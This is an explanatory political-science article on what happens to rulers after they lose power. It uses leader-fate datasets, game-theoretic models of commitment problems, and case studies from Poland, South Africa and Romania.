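# Safe exit, exile and amnesty for deposed rulers

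## What happens to rulers after they lose power?

A ruler has a safe exit if they keep their life, freedom and livelihood after leaving power. Heads of government in rich democracies mostly take this for granted. Elsewhere, rulers who lost office have often been exiled, jailed or killed within months, and a ruler who expects this has a strong reason to stay in power. Mediators, successors and foreign governments therefore sometimes offer rulers an exit guarantee, which is any promise or arrangement intended to ensure a safe exit.

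### The vocabulary

Wim Kok left power safely without bargaining for his safety. He resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia, then took well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, *Introducing Archigos*, 2009).

Exile means living abroad after losing power because staying at home would be dangerous. It can be short. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) describes how a coup drove President Makarios III of Cyprus to Britain in 1974 and how he returned as president five months later. A foreign state that shelters a deposed ruler is called a sanctuary state. Saudi Arabia became one for Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011, after France had turned him away. The Saudis barred him from politics, a Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison, and he died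 in 2019 without going home. Russia now shelters Bashar al-Assad of Syria, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) mentions his comfortable life in Moscow.

An amnesty is a legal act that bars punishment of named persons or groups for past deeds. Guinea-Bissau's legislature passed one in March 2005 for João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira, the president whom rebels had driven out in 1999. He returned two months later and won that year's presidential election. Immunity also blocks prosecution, but a person has it because of a present or former office. On 31 December 1999, the day Boris Yeltsin resigned as Russia's president, acting president Vladimir Putin signed a decree giving former presidents immunity and a pension.

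Rulers sometimes turn down offers of safe exit. In 2011, when Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire, a former history professor, was refusing to leave office, President Obama reportedly offered him asylum in the United States and a visiting post at Boston University. Klaas describes the offer in *It's distasteful* (2016), an extract from his book on Western policy towards despots. Gbagbo stayed, fought and ended up a prisoner. Stubbornness may explain some refusals, but a better explanation is that rulers distrust the offers, because once they give up power, the people who must honour the promise will be able to break it.

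### How researchers record a ruler's fate

Much of the statistical work on fallen rulers relies on Archigos, a dataset built by the political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza. The version they introduced in 2009 covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and contains 3,025 spells in office, so a person who ruled twice appears twice. Half of the spells lasted two years or less, and one in twenty lasted more than sixteen years.

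For each country, Archigos lists one effective leader at a time, the person who actually exercised power. This is the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential system. It is also the president in the mixed systems of Finland, France and Portugal, because presidents there usually control foreign policy. In communist states it is generally the party chairman. Rafael Trujillo was not president of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, but Archigos lists him as its leader throughout because he still ran the country.

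A regular exit follows the country's own rules and conventions, as when a ruler retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. A dictator who hands over to a designated heir also leaves regularly, so a regular exit need not be democratic. An irregular exit, such as a coup, revolt or assassination, breaks the rules, nearly always through force or the threat of it. Among leaders who lost office after 1918, a country's own soldiers, acting without foreign support, removed 256, while rebels removed 54 and popular protest removed only 31.

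Removal by a foreign state is a separate category, but only where that state acted directly, for instance by invading. The overthrows of Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran and Salvador Allende in Chile count as ordinary irregular exits because domestic forces carried out both coups, regardless of any outside role in arranging them.

The compilers then record whether the ruler went unpunished, was exiled, was imprisoned or died. They count refuge in a foreign embassy as exile and house arrest as imprisonment. If a ruler suffered more than one of these outcomes, they record only the worst. They consider only the first year after the exit, so that the outcome reflects what the ruler did in office and not a later dispute. Because of this limit, Augusto Pinochet of Chile appears in the data as unpunished, although British police arrested him in London eight years after he gave up the presidency.

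### How much worse irregular exits end

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, used an earlier version of the data to compare exits between 1919 and 2003. Of the 1,298 rulers who left in a regular manner, 92 percent came to no harm in the following year and 8 percent were exiled, jailed or killed. Of the 473 who left in an irregular manner, 20 percent came to no harm, 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent were jailed and 18 percent were killed. Goemans counted only one killing after a regular exit, compared with 83 after irregular exits.

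The 2009 article reaches back to 1875 and separates out the rulers whom foreign states deposed.

| Manner of exit, 1875–2004 | Rulers | Unharmed | Exile | Jail | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular, by domestic forces | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Deposed by a foreign state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

The two sets of figures match closely, but they do not independently confirm each other because they come from successive versions of the same dataset, and the longer period includes the shorter one.

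Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because an assassination counts as both an irregular exit and a death. Even with all deaths excluded, 76 percent of the remaining rulers in the irregular row went into exile or to jail.

Where exile belongs on the scale is more debatable. Goemans and his co-authors treat it as a punishment, but a ruler who flees may be getting the safe exit he wanted. Kubota and colleagues traced 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014 and found that 58 percent had returned home, after absences of one day to 27 years. The published version of that study, *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa 2025), concludes that researchers should reconsider grouping exile with imprisonment and execution. It also reports that most exiled leaders eventually return and resume power. The claim that most resume power goes further than the counts in the 2022 draft,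 where at most about 41 of the 91 held public office again.

The contrast between irregular and regular exits is sharper when exile is excluded. In the 2009 figures, 38 percent of rulers whom domestic forces removed irregularly went to jail or died, compared with 2 percent of those who left regularly.

It is harder to establish whether the way a ruler leaves office causes his later fate. Rulers who have killed or looted may cling to power because they expect punishment, so that only force can remove them. In that case, the expected punishment leads to the irregular exit, rather than the reverse. Goemans explains how the exit could affect the ruler's fate: the leaders of a successful coup want to stop their predecessor from rallying supporters and returning, and they can do so by exiling, jailing or executing him. Both processes are probably at work, and a cross-tabulation cannot separate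 them, so the figures do not show that a brutal ruler could have cut his risk from 80 percent to 8 by retiring.

### Where the danger lies, and how current the figures are

The risk of exile, jail or death after losing power varies widely between countries. By Klaas's count, 23 percent of the rulers who lost power in sub-Saharan Africa between the end of the Cold War and 2016 went into exile, around 8 percent went to jail and 5 percent were killed, which is more than one in three in total. For non-Western countries as a whole since 1989, he gives 6.5 percent jailed and 2 percent killed. For Western Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, he gives zero on every measure.

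Klaas's figure of zero holds only for the first year or so after a ruler leaves office, since South Korea jailed its former president Roh Tae-woo in 1995, more than two years after he left. Since Klaas wrote, it has stopped holding even for that period. South Korea jailed Park Geun-hye within weeks of the constitutional court's decision to remove her in March 2017. Klaas infers from the African odds that election-rigging and repression become rational for a ruler who faces them. Researchers dispute whether the threat of prosecution in particular makes incumbents cling to office.

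No comparable count of rulers' fates runs up to the present. Version 4.1 of *Archigos*, on the University of Rochester's page, ends on 31 December 2015 and comes with almost 900 pages of notes on individual cases. A copy in an R package has 3,409 records, according to RDocumentation's *Archigos* entry. The Leader Survival Data, described in *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), apply the Archigos categories of exit to rulers as far back as 1789 and add finer ones, such as death in battle, but do not code what happened to rulers afterwards. *National Political Leaders and Causes of Death* (Smith) lists leaders up to January 2022 and gives a cause of death for those who died within ten years of leaving office. Anyone who wants the share of rulers jailed or exiled since 2016 would have to code the cases by hand.

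### Why the life after office shapes conduct in office

Since Anthony Downs published *An Economic Theory of Democracy* in 1957, political scientists have commonly assumed that leaders choose policies in order to stay in office. Goemans objects that rulers also consider what will happen to them after they lose power. Two rulers with the same odds of keeping power may behave quite differently if one expects a safe retirement and the other expects execution.

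A little algebra makes the point exact. Let office be worth B to a ruler and let life after losing it be worth F. In some dispute the ruler can concede, which leaves a probability q of keeping office, or fight, which raises the probability to p at a cost c. Fighting is the better choice when

(p − q)(B − F) > c.

Suppose two rulers each value office at 100 and have the same chance of keeping it. Fighting would raise that chance by ten percentage points but lose each of them 5. The first ruler concedes, because he expects a pleasant retirement, worth 80, and would gain only 0.1 × 20 = 2 from fighting. The second fights, because he expects prison, worth −100, and would gain 0.1 × 200 = 20.

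Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), build and test a full bargaining model of war based on these two quantities. They find that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on their tenure (a small p − q, in the notation above) and when losing office is less punishing (a high F). The model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars. It also suggests one reason democracies seldom fight one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace: their leaders risk less by conceding because they fare comparatively well after losing office.

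The concessions in that study go to foreign governments. Giving up office is a much larger concession, and the evidence on war may not apply to it, but the same calculation does. A ruler who steps down has no chance of keeping power, so q falls to zero. With the numbers above, rulers who expect a pleasant retirement fight on only if their chance of winning exceeds 25 percent, while those who expect prison whether they step down or lose fight on if it exceeds 2.5 percent. Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for fighting on at long odds because losing later is no worse than giving up now.

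An exit guarantee is meant to make leaving now better than losing later. If a guarantee raises the value of leaving at once from −100 to 0, while defeat after a fight still means prison, fighting on makes sense for the second ruler only with a better than 52 percent chance of winning. This assumes the ruler believes the guarantee. The more doubtful the promise, the less it is worth.

Goemans adds that a ruler's choices affect the manner of exit as well as its likelihood. He estimated the risks of regular and irregular removal separately and found that defeat in war sharply raises the risk of an irregular exit but barely changes the risk of a regular one. For a leader who came to power irregularly and heads a mixed regime, part democratic and part authoritarian, the chance of irregular removal within a year is 15 percent if the country stays at peace and 37 percent after the leader starts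 a war and loses it. Starting a conflict is nevertheless associated with a lower risk of irregular removal unless it ends in defeat in a full war. One reason may be that the officers most likely to plot are away at the front.

Goemans gives the example of Idi Amin, who sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 in pursuit of mutineers from his own army. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandans, apparently mutineers who had been executed and laid out to look like battle casualties. Goemans warns that rulers choose their wars, and he did not model that choice in these estimates. Rulers who already fear a coup may be the ones who start wars.

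Goemans's earlier work on the First World War fits the pattern. German and Russian leaders kept fighting after they realised they were losing, and he found that the fate they expected after losing office could explain this, but the odds of losing office could not.

A bad fate after office does not keep people from seeking power. Goemans and colleagues found that 64 percent of Haiti's past leaders had been punished after leaving office. Between 1908 and 1915, Haitian presidents went into exile or were killed by a bomb, by execution or, in the last case, by a crowd that had dragged the president out of the French legation. Goemans and colleagues suggest that candidates kept coming forward because the presidency offered the chance of a fortune and added little danger, since contenders out of power already risked persecution by whoever held it.

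## Why is a promise of safety hard to believe once power is handed over?

Rulers who turn down exit guarantees because they distrust them face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would accept fails because one side could later gain by breaking it. Krcmaric (2014) argues in *The Price of Justice* that this helps explain why some civil wars drag on after one side is almost certain to lose.

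The same difficulty arises in transitions to democracy without a war. Adam Przeworski remarked in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that an opposition has to be prudent while the regime can still use force against it, but would like to be resolute once that danger has passed. The regime's leaders can foresee this. Sutter points out in *Settling Old Scores* (1995) that both a regime's supporters and its opponents can gain from a peaceful opening, and that other writers credit negotiated pacts with making such openings possible. But a pact to leave the old rulers alone is hard to trust, because the new rulers will soon control the courts that would have to enforce it.

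### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

A ruler might have a 40 percent chance of keeping power if he fights, and face punishment if he loses. If he values office at 10, a safe exit at 2 and punishment at −20, fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 to him on average, so he would much rather retire safely.

His opponents also value office at 10. Fighting would lower their payoff by 3 whether they won or lost. Punishing the ruler after taking power would be worth an extra 1 to them, because it would please their supporters and remove a man who might come back. With a 0.6 chance of winning, their expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 11 − 3 = 3.6. If the ruler retires and they leave him alone, they get 10. The safe exit is well inside the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

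Before the handover, the opposition sincerely prefers this settlement to a fight. Afterwards, the ruler can no longer fight, and the opposition gets 11 if it punishes him and 10 if it keeps its promise, so it punishes him. The ruler foresees this and refuses to leave, because he would get −20 if punished and −8 if he fought. The opposition loses a settlement worth 6.4 more to it than fighting, because it would later gain 1 by breaking its promise. It would be better off if it could find a way to bind itself to that promise.

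Few rulers are certain that the other side will break its word. Let t be the ruler's estimate of the chance that his successors keep the promise, and h his chance of holding on. Leaving is worth 2t − 20(1 − t) and fighting is worth 10h − 20(1 − h), so he leaves when

t > 30h / 22.

| Chance of holding on | Value of fighting | Trust he needs before he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 55% |
| 50% | −5 | 68% |
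| 60% | −2 | 82% |
| 70% | 1 | 95% |
| 80% | 4 | No promise is enough |

The cut-off is about 73 percent. Above it, fighting is better for the ruler than even a completely reliable promise, so the opposition has to make the exit itself more attractive. At 80 percent, the exit must be worth more than 4 to a ruler who is certain the promise will be honoured, and more than 6.7 to one who gives it a 90 percent chance.

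Less obviously, harsher punishment lowers the trust a ruler needs before he will accept a promise of safety. A ruler with a 40 percent chance of holding on needs 55 percent trust if his loss from punishment is 20. If the loss is only 5, he needs 86 percent, because he also has less to fear from losing a fight. If it is 100, he needs 43 percent, barely more than his chance of winning. A ruler who expects to die if things go wrong is in effect comparing the chance that his army will keep him alive with the chance that his enemies will keep their word.

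These calculations assume that a betrayed ruler suffers as much as a defeated one. If betrayal meant jail, at −10, while defeat still meant −20, the ruler in the first row would need only 17 percent trust to leave. The numbers are invented, and real rulers may misjudge their own. A ruler who hears only from flatterers will overestimate his chance of holding on, and so demand more trust before leaving than his position warrants.

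### Why honest intentions are not enough

Much of the theory comes from research on war between states. War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both states prefer to it, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents them from reaching one. Part of his answer is that no authority can make states keep their bargains. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheated partner can retaliate next time, but a dead gunslinger or an executed ruler cannot.

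The states in Fearon's models understand each other's motives perfectly. They mistrust each other because of what one of them will be able to gain later, so assurances of good intentions do not remove the mistrust. In practice, it helps somewhat if an opposition leader sincerely wishes his predecessor well, but he may lose office to someone who does not.

Fearon's explanation of preventive war closely fits a handover of power. A declining state may attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. To adapt the idea, suppose that control of a country is worth 1 a year and that each year counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A ruler with a 40 percent chance of winning it all values fighting at 4, minus what the fight costs him. If he hands over power, he can be sure of only the first year's income, worth 1, because his opponents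 can stop paying after that. He therefore fights unless fighting would cost him more than 3, whatever they promise for later years.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war fit a single condition. Bargaining breaks down when what one side can secure by force is about to rise by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest case, with patient states and a fight that destroys a fraction d of the stakes, they go to war if the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d / (1 − d). If fighting would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the limit is 25 percentage points. A handover that raised the opposition's chance of winning from 60 percent to nearly 100 would far exceed it. The formula sets the limit slightly too high for such a handover, because it assumes that the weaker side can still put up a costly fight afterwards.

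One objection to applying these models of war to deposed rulers is that states can divide territory, but a ruler is either executed or spared. Powell replies that a deal exists even when the stakes cannot be divided, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war and avoid the losses of fighting. But they have no one who could make the loser accept the result.

### What can hold the new rulers to their word

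Four of the five common remedies try to ensure that the new rulers would lose more than they gain by betraying the old one. The fifth, exile, puts the old ruler out of their reach.

A departing ruler can try to protect himself by keeping some force or office. Pinochet remained commander of Chile's army until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency. In December 1990 and again in May 1993, while investigators were looking into army payments to his son, the army put soldiers on alert or displayed them armed in the capital. This protection depends on the successors' fear of what the old ruler can still do, which also gives them a reason to get rid of him as soon as they safely can. It weakens as his officers retire. Outgoing regimes often draft their own constitutions and amnesty laws as well, but those also need someone to enforce them.

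In negotiations, both sides tend to care more about who controls the army than about who holds other offices. In the talks to end white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the prime minister, Ian Smith, insisted on white control of the police and army during the transition, in case the African side went back on the agreement. Robert Mugabe, who led part of the rebel movement, said he would rather see Smith hold every seat in parliament and his own side control the army than the reverse. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, quotes both men to help explain why most civil wars end in outright victory. Unlike states that make peace, which keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, the parties to a civil war have to merge their forces, and once they disarm they can neither enforce the settlement nor survive an attack.

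**Handing over in stages.** Powell's condition suggests that a transfer of power in small steps might succeed where a single handover would fail. He discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that gives its holder military strength. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state takes the territory bit by bit, each time demanding as much as the weaker one will accept. Bargaining can fail, however, over a mountain pass or river whose loss would change the odds abruptly. A ruler can give up the transport ministry at little risk, but giving up the ministries that run the army and police is like losing the mountain pass.

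Small steps can also look like the start of something worse. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939. Its government refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Walter doubts that the parties can design a safe staged transition by themselves. However slowly they disarm, they eventually reach a point where they can no longer defend themselves, and an opponent can wait for it. New institutions do little to reassure them because former partisans staff them. She adds that groups often reject even a plan that is 95 percent safe. The worked example gives some reason to question that last claim, since a ruler with a 40 percent chance of winning should gladly accept 95 percent safety, however terrible the punishment. If groups in his position refuse, they must overrate their chances,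 dread annihilation more than an expected-value calculation reflects, or doubt that the plan is really 95 percent safe.

**Outside guarantors.** Walter's main remedy is a foreign power that promises to protect both sides while they disarm. She argues that, to be credible, this power needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish a violator, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already stationed where fighters hand in their weapons. She tested the idea on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, compared with only two of the 35 without one.

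That contrast overstates the case. The parties never negotiated in 24 of the 35 wars, so the fairer comparison is six out of six against two out of 11. Foreign powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold. And Walter explains in a footnote that she counted a massive foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so her definition of a guarantee partly depends on the outcome. Her two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, do support her reasoning, because neither side in those wars had a standing partisan army to disband. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees need force behind them. Central America's civil wars ended in negotiated settlements although no foreign power sent an army to impose the terms.

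A guarantor's promise can also lapse. Sudan's rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 until Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, personally guaranteed their safety. His army deposed him two years later. Sudan's government eventually dismantled the self-rule it had promised the south, and war resumed in 1983. Walter still counts the agreement as a success because the peace lasted at least five years.

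Krcmaric calls exile the best guarantee a ruler can have against his old enemies, since they cannot reach him. But the ruler's safety then depends on his host, who can also change his mind.

A deposed ruler can hold damaging secrets about his successors as hostages for his own safety. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other. Similarly, a ruler without an army can deter his successors from betraying him by threatening to publish their secrets. The threat doesn't work against successors who have nothing to hide, and a secret no longer protects him once he has published it.

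### Poland's Round Table

In the Round Table talks of February to April 1989, Poland's communist government and the Solidarity opposition agreed to hold partly free elections. Solidarity could contest 35 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and every seat in a new Senate. In June it won all the Sejm seats open to it and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, an adviser to Solidarity, became prime minister.

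According to Nalepa's *Captured Commitments* (2010), communist leaders in several countries offered free elections in return for promises of amnesty that no institution could enforce, and many of the parties that won then kept those promises. She finds both decisions puzzling.

Nalepa's explanation is that the secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition. The regime knew who they were, but the opposition did not know how many of its own members had informed, so exposing the old regime's collaborators might ruin its own people. In a simple version, exposure is worth 10 to the new government and costs it 2 for each of its own politicians exposed, so it will keep the files closed if it expects to find more than five. The promise is most likely to be kept where infiltration was heavy, or where the opposition thinks it was. Nalepa uses the same argument in *Skeletons in the closet*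 to explain why the countries of East Central Europe took up the question at different times.

Poland's later politics lend this some support. Mazowiecki announced that a "thick line" would separate the past from the present. The phrase came to stand for his leniency towards the communists, although Szczerbiak (2014), in *Explaining patterns of lustration and communist security service file access*, notes that Mazowiecki was disclaiming responsibility for the economic damage they had left behind. Lustration is the vetting of public figures for secret links with the communist security services. In May 1992 the Sejm voted by 186 to 15 to make the interior minister name the senior officials who had collaborated. A week later he delivered secret lists of 66 leading figures whom the archives allegedly recorded as informers. They included Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's founding leader and then president,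 and two party leaders who had called for lustration. The lists leaked at once, and the next day the Sejm dismissed the government by 273 votes to 119.

The vote for disclosure is compatible with Nalepa's account, even though politicians who feared the files would be unlikely to demand their contents. In her account, the opposition does not know what the files hold, so politicians who believed their own side was clean would have voted for disclosure. They then learned otherwise from the list. The vote against the government is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government led a weak minority coalition that already had many enemies.

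A simpler explanation for the early restraint is that communists still held powerful posts. Szczerbiak points out that they kept the defence and interior ministries, and with them the army and the security services, until July 1990. Their former leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, was president until that December. A new government might well have left such people alone whatever the files contained. Both explanations predict restraint up to the end of 1990.

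After 1990 the communists no longer held those posts, yet Poland passed no lustration law until 1997. This delay favours Nalepa's explanation over one based on force. But communist successor parties won the 1993 election and had their own reasons to keep lustration off the agenda. The comparison with Czechoslovakia is also inconclusive. Czechoslovakia excluded former collaborators from many public posts as early as 1991, but its communist regime had refused to bargain until mass protests forced it to, and so had less power left to protect its people.

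The protection of Poland's former communist rulers did not last. The 1997 law required about 20,000 officials and candidates for office to declare whether they had worked for the security services. It punished only those who lied, banning them from public office for ten years. In 2005 a journalist posted a list of 240,000 names from the archives online, without distinguishing informers from victims. Jaruzelski faced charges in his last years but died in 2014 without a conviction. In 2012 a court gave the former interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, a suspended sentence for his part in imposing martial law in 1981.

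Cultures of History's *The Bolek Affair* reports that Wałęsa's police files were found in Kiszczak's flat after his death, along with photographs of private talks between the two sides at Magdalenka, near Warsaw. Many on the nationalist right took the find as proof of a secret pact between former dissidents and the security services. It shows at least that a man with much to fear from the new government privately held damaging papers on its most famous leader. It does not show whether he ever threatened to use them, but Nalepa's explanation requires only that Solidarity's politicians suspected such papers existed.

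### South Africa's sunset clauses

South Africa's outgoing government accepted temporary protections. In 1992 the talks between President F. W. de Klerk's National Party and the African National Congress (ANC), led by Nelson Mandela, were in trouble. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a close ally of the ANC, proposed a "sunset clause" that would guarantee the old rulers a share of power for a fixed number of years. He also suggested honouring civil servants' contracts or paying them to retire, and offering an amnesty to people who fully disclosed what they had done.

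Slovo argued that the ANC had not defeated its enemy and that the army, police and civil service could wreck a new democracy if they had nothing to hope for from it. Some in the ANC attacked his proposal as a surrender, but the leadership adopted much of it in November 1992. The side that expected to win was offering to restrict what it could do in power, as the opposition in the worked example would have liked to.

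The interim constitution of 1993 turned the idea into rules. Until 1999, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 could claim a proportional share of the cabinet. Civil servants kept their jobs and pension rights. In the election of April 1994 the National Party won 82 seats, and De Klerk became a deputy president under Mandela. He took his party out of the government in June 1996, nearly three years early, after the assembly adopted a permanent constitution that did not require power-sharing after 1999. The new rulers did not prosecute him, and he died at home in Cape Town in 2021.

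The clauses protected posts and pensions but gave nobody immunity from prosecution. While the power-sharing government was in office, prosecutors charged Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, with murder over a 1987 massacre. The court acquitted him. Amnesty came through a separate process that required applicants to confess.

De Klerk may have accepted a guarantee that would expire because he needed protection only for the first few years. Walter's work suggests that former enemies are most exposed in that period, before a new army and new courts have proved themselves, and may not need protection afterward. De Klerk may also have had little choice. He had earlier sought a permanent share of power for his party, and he settled for five years when his bargaining position had weakened. Either reason could explain why he accepted, so his decision does not show which mattered more.

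Nor can anyone say how much the clauses contributed to the peaceful result. White South Africans still owned most of the land and the large companies, and white officers still held most senior posts in the army. The ANC had good reasons not to drive them out, whatever the constitution required. It also never tried to remove the National Party from the cabinet before 1999. The ANC held 63 percent of the seats, short of the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the clauses alone, so nobody learned whether it would have kept them if it could have repealed them.

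## Why would a winner spare a defeated rival at all?

A ruler who has given up his army, his ministries and his secrets has no way to make his successors keep their word. They may spare him anyway, because they expect to lose power one day and want the next victor to spare them. The economists Egorov and Sonin modeled this reasoning mathematically in *The Killing Game* (2005) and published a revised version in 2015.

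Some victors kill a defeated ruler rather than spare him. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers captured Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's communist ruler, as he fled a revolution. After a hurried trial on Christmas Day, a military court condemned him and his wife to death, and a firing squad shot them. Gelu Voican Voiculescu, whom the new government had put in charge of the trial and burial, said in 1995 that the choice had been "either them, or us". Had Ceaușescu regained power, he would hardly have spared the people who overthrew him.

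### The rules of the game

Time is divided into infinitely many periods, each with one ruler and at most one challenger from an endless queue of identical people. If there is a challenger, the two fight, and the ruler wins with probability p. The winner then executes the loser or lets him go.

Office is worth Y per period, and life out of office is worth nothing. Execution reduces the victim's payoff by D. Each period counts for β times as much as the one before it, where β is less than 1. A spared loser returns as the challenger in the next period. If the winner kills him, a new challenger appears in the next period only with probability μ, so the winner may face no challenger for a time. In the 2005 paper, that time is at most one period. In the example below, it lasts until a new challenger arrives, which happens with probability μ in each period.

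Killing also leaves a record. The players look at one feature of the past, the number of losers each of the two rivals has killed, which everybody knows. As Egorov and Sonin (2026) make clear in their survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, nobody infers anything about character from these numbers, because all the players have the same temperament. A killing endangers the killer only because later victors respond to it.

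An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only his own. This game has many equilibria, and Egorov and Sonin discard any in which a ruler could make himself safer by killing more people. They argue that a ruler can easily fake cruelty by killing someone but cannot easily fake mercy.

### An eye for an eye

Suppose a challenger who has killed no one defeats a ruler who has killed several rivals. If the challenger spares him, the ruler may regain office. He would then probably kill the challenger, since one more killing would add little to the danger he already faces. The challenger foresees this and kills the ruler. The ruler can also foresee that he will be killed if he loses, so he has no reason to spare the rivals he defeats.

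Egorov and Sonin call the resulting pattern the talion law, after the principle of an eye for an eye. Suppose a ruler faces an opponent who has never killed. A victorious ruler is certain to kill the opponent if and only if he would have been certain to be killed had he lost. The opponent is certain to spare only a ruler who has killed nobody. When neither killing is certain, the ruler's risk of being killed after losing rises with each of his past killings, while his own chance of killing a defeated opponent stays the same from the first killing on.

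### When mercy can last

If every other winner kills defeated rivals, a winner does best to kill too, because mercy would leave a rival alive and would not be returned if the winner later lost. An equilibrium in which every winner kills therefore exists for any parameter values.

Mercy needs more favourable conditions. Let V(0) be the value of winning and sparing to someone who has killed nobody and expects his rival to spare him in turn. Let Z(0) be the value of winning and killing to the same person, if every later victor will then kill him. An equilibrium in which winners spare each other exists only if

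Z(0) ≤ V(0).

Under the rules above, the two values are

V(0) = Y(1 − βp) / [(1 − β)(1 + β − 2βp)]

Z(0) = [Y − βμ(1 − p)D] / [1 − β + βμ(1 − p)].

Suppose β is 0.9, p is 0.5, Y is 1, and killing has no moral cost for the killer. If winners always spare, two rivals trade office back and forth forever. Office is worth 10 in total, of which the current winner can expect 5.5 and the loser 4.5, so V(0) is 5.5.

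Now let μ be 0.1, a 10 percent chance per period of a new challenger. A winner who kills gets 1 at once. In the next period he rules in peace with probability 0.9 and has to fight with probability 0.1, and he loses half of his fights. His value solves

Z = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9Z + 0.1 × (0.5Z − 0.5D)],

which gives Z = (1 − 0.045D) / 0.145. If death costs 2, always killing is worth about 6.3, which is better than 5.5, and mercy cannot last. If death costs 10, always killing is worth about 3.8, and mercy can be an equilibrium. The break-even cost is 4.5, or four and a half periods in office.

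Even when the loss from death is only 2, both rivals would be better off if they could choose a rule of sparing the loser before their first fight. Each would have an even chance of getting 5.5 or 4.5, an average of 5, compared with only about 2.1 under a rule of killing the loser. Both would therefore agree to spare the loser, but the winner would then gain about 0.8 by breaking the agreement, which is the commitment problem again.

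When death counts as a loss of 10, a winner has no wish to break an agreement between rivals to spare each other, but the rivals may never reach one. A winner who showed mercy while everyone else killed could expect a payoff of about −6.4, compared with 3.8 from killing. No single ruler can switch the country between killing and mercy, even though everyone would prefer mercy.

Some rulers have tried to limit the killing of rivals by decree. About 1500 BC King Telipinu of the Hittites, in what is now Turkey, ordered that nobles be executed only after a trial before the council, never in secret, and that a traitor's innocent family keep their lives and property. Egorov and Sonin see the decree as an attempt to stop chains of killing. But it had no outside enforcer, and about a century later Muwatalli I murdered his predecessor and courtiers then murdered him.

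The length of the quiet period matters as much as the size of the loss from death. Under the 2005 rule, which allows at most one quiet period, killing would be worth only about 1.7 in the example where that loss is set at 2, so mercy could last.

### What makes victors more tolerant

Egorov and Sonin measure tolerance by the largest number of killings a ruler can commit and still have some chance of mercy. Tolerance rises as the loss from being executed grows relative to the value of office. In the example, when that loss is 10, a ruler who has killed even once has no chance of mercy. From about 17.6, there is an equilibrium in which a ruler may be spared after one killing, and from about 42 he may be spared after two. A small threat can be enough to deter the first killing. When the loss is 20, a 4 percent risk of execution after each later defeat removes any gain from it.

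Tolerance also rises with μ, the chance per period that a new challenger appears, because killing one rival achieves little if another soon takes his place. In the example, mercy can last when μ exceeds about 18 percent, even if an executed rival loses nothing except his chance of returning to office.

The two versions of the paper disagree about the incumbent's advantage in a fight. In the 2005 version tolerance falls as rulers become harder to beat, and in the published one it rises. The arithmetic here agrees with the 2005 version, as long as killing has no cost to the killer in itself:

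| Ruler's chance of winning a fight | Value of sparing | Value of killing, if death costs 10 | Cost of death needed for mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 6.1 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 8.3 | 28.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 9.8 | 75.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.91 | 9.98 | 88.3 |

If holding office gives a ruler a large advantage, his rival gains that advantage by defeating him. The deposed ruler would then have little chance of regaining office, so being spared would be worth less to him.

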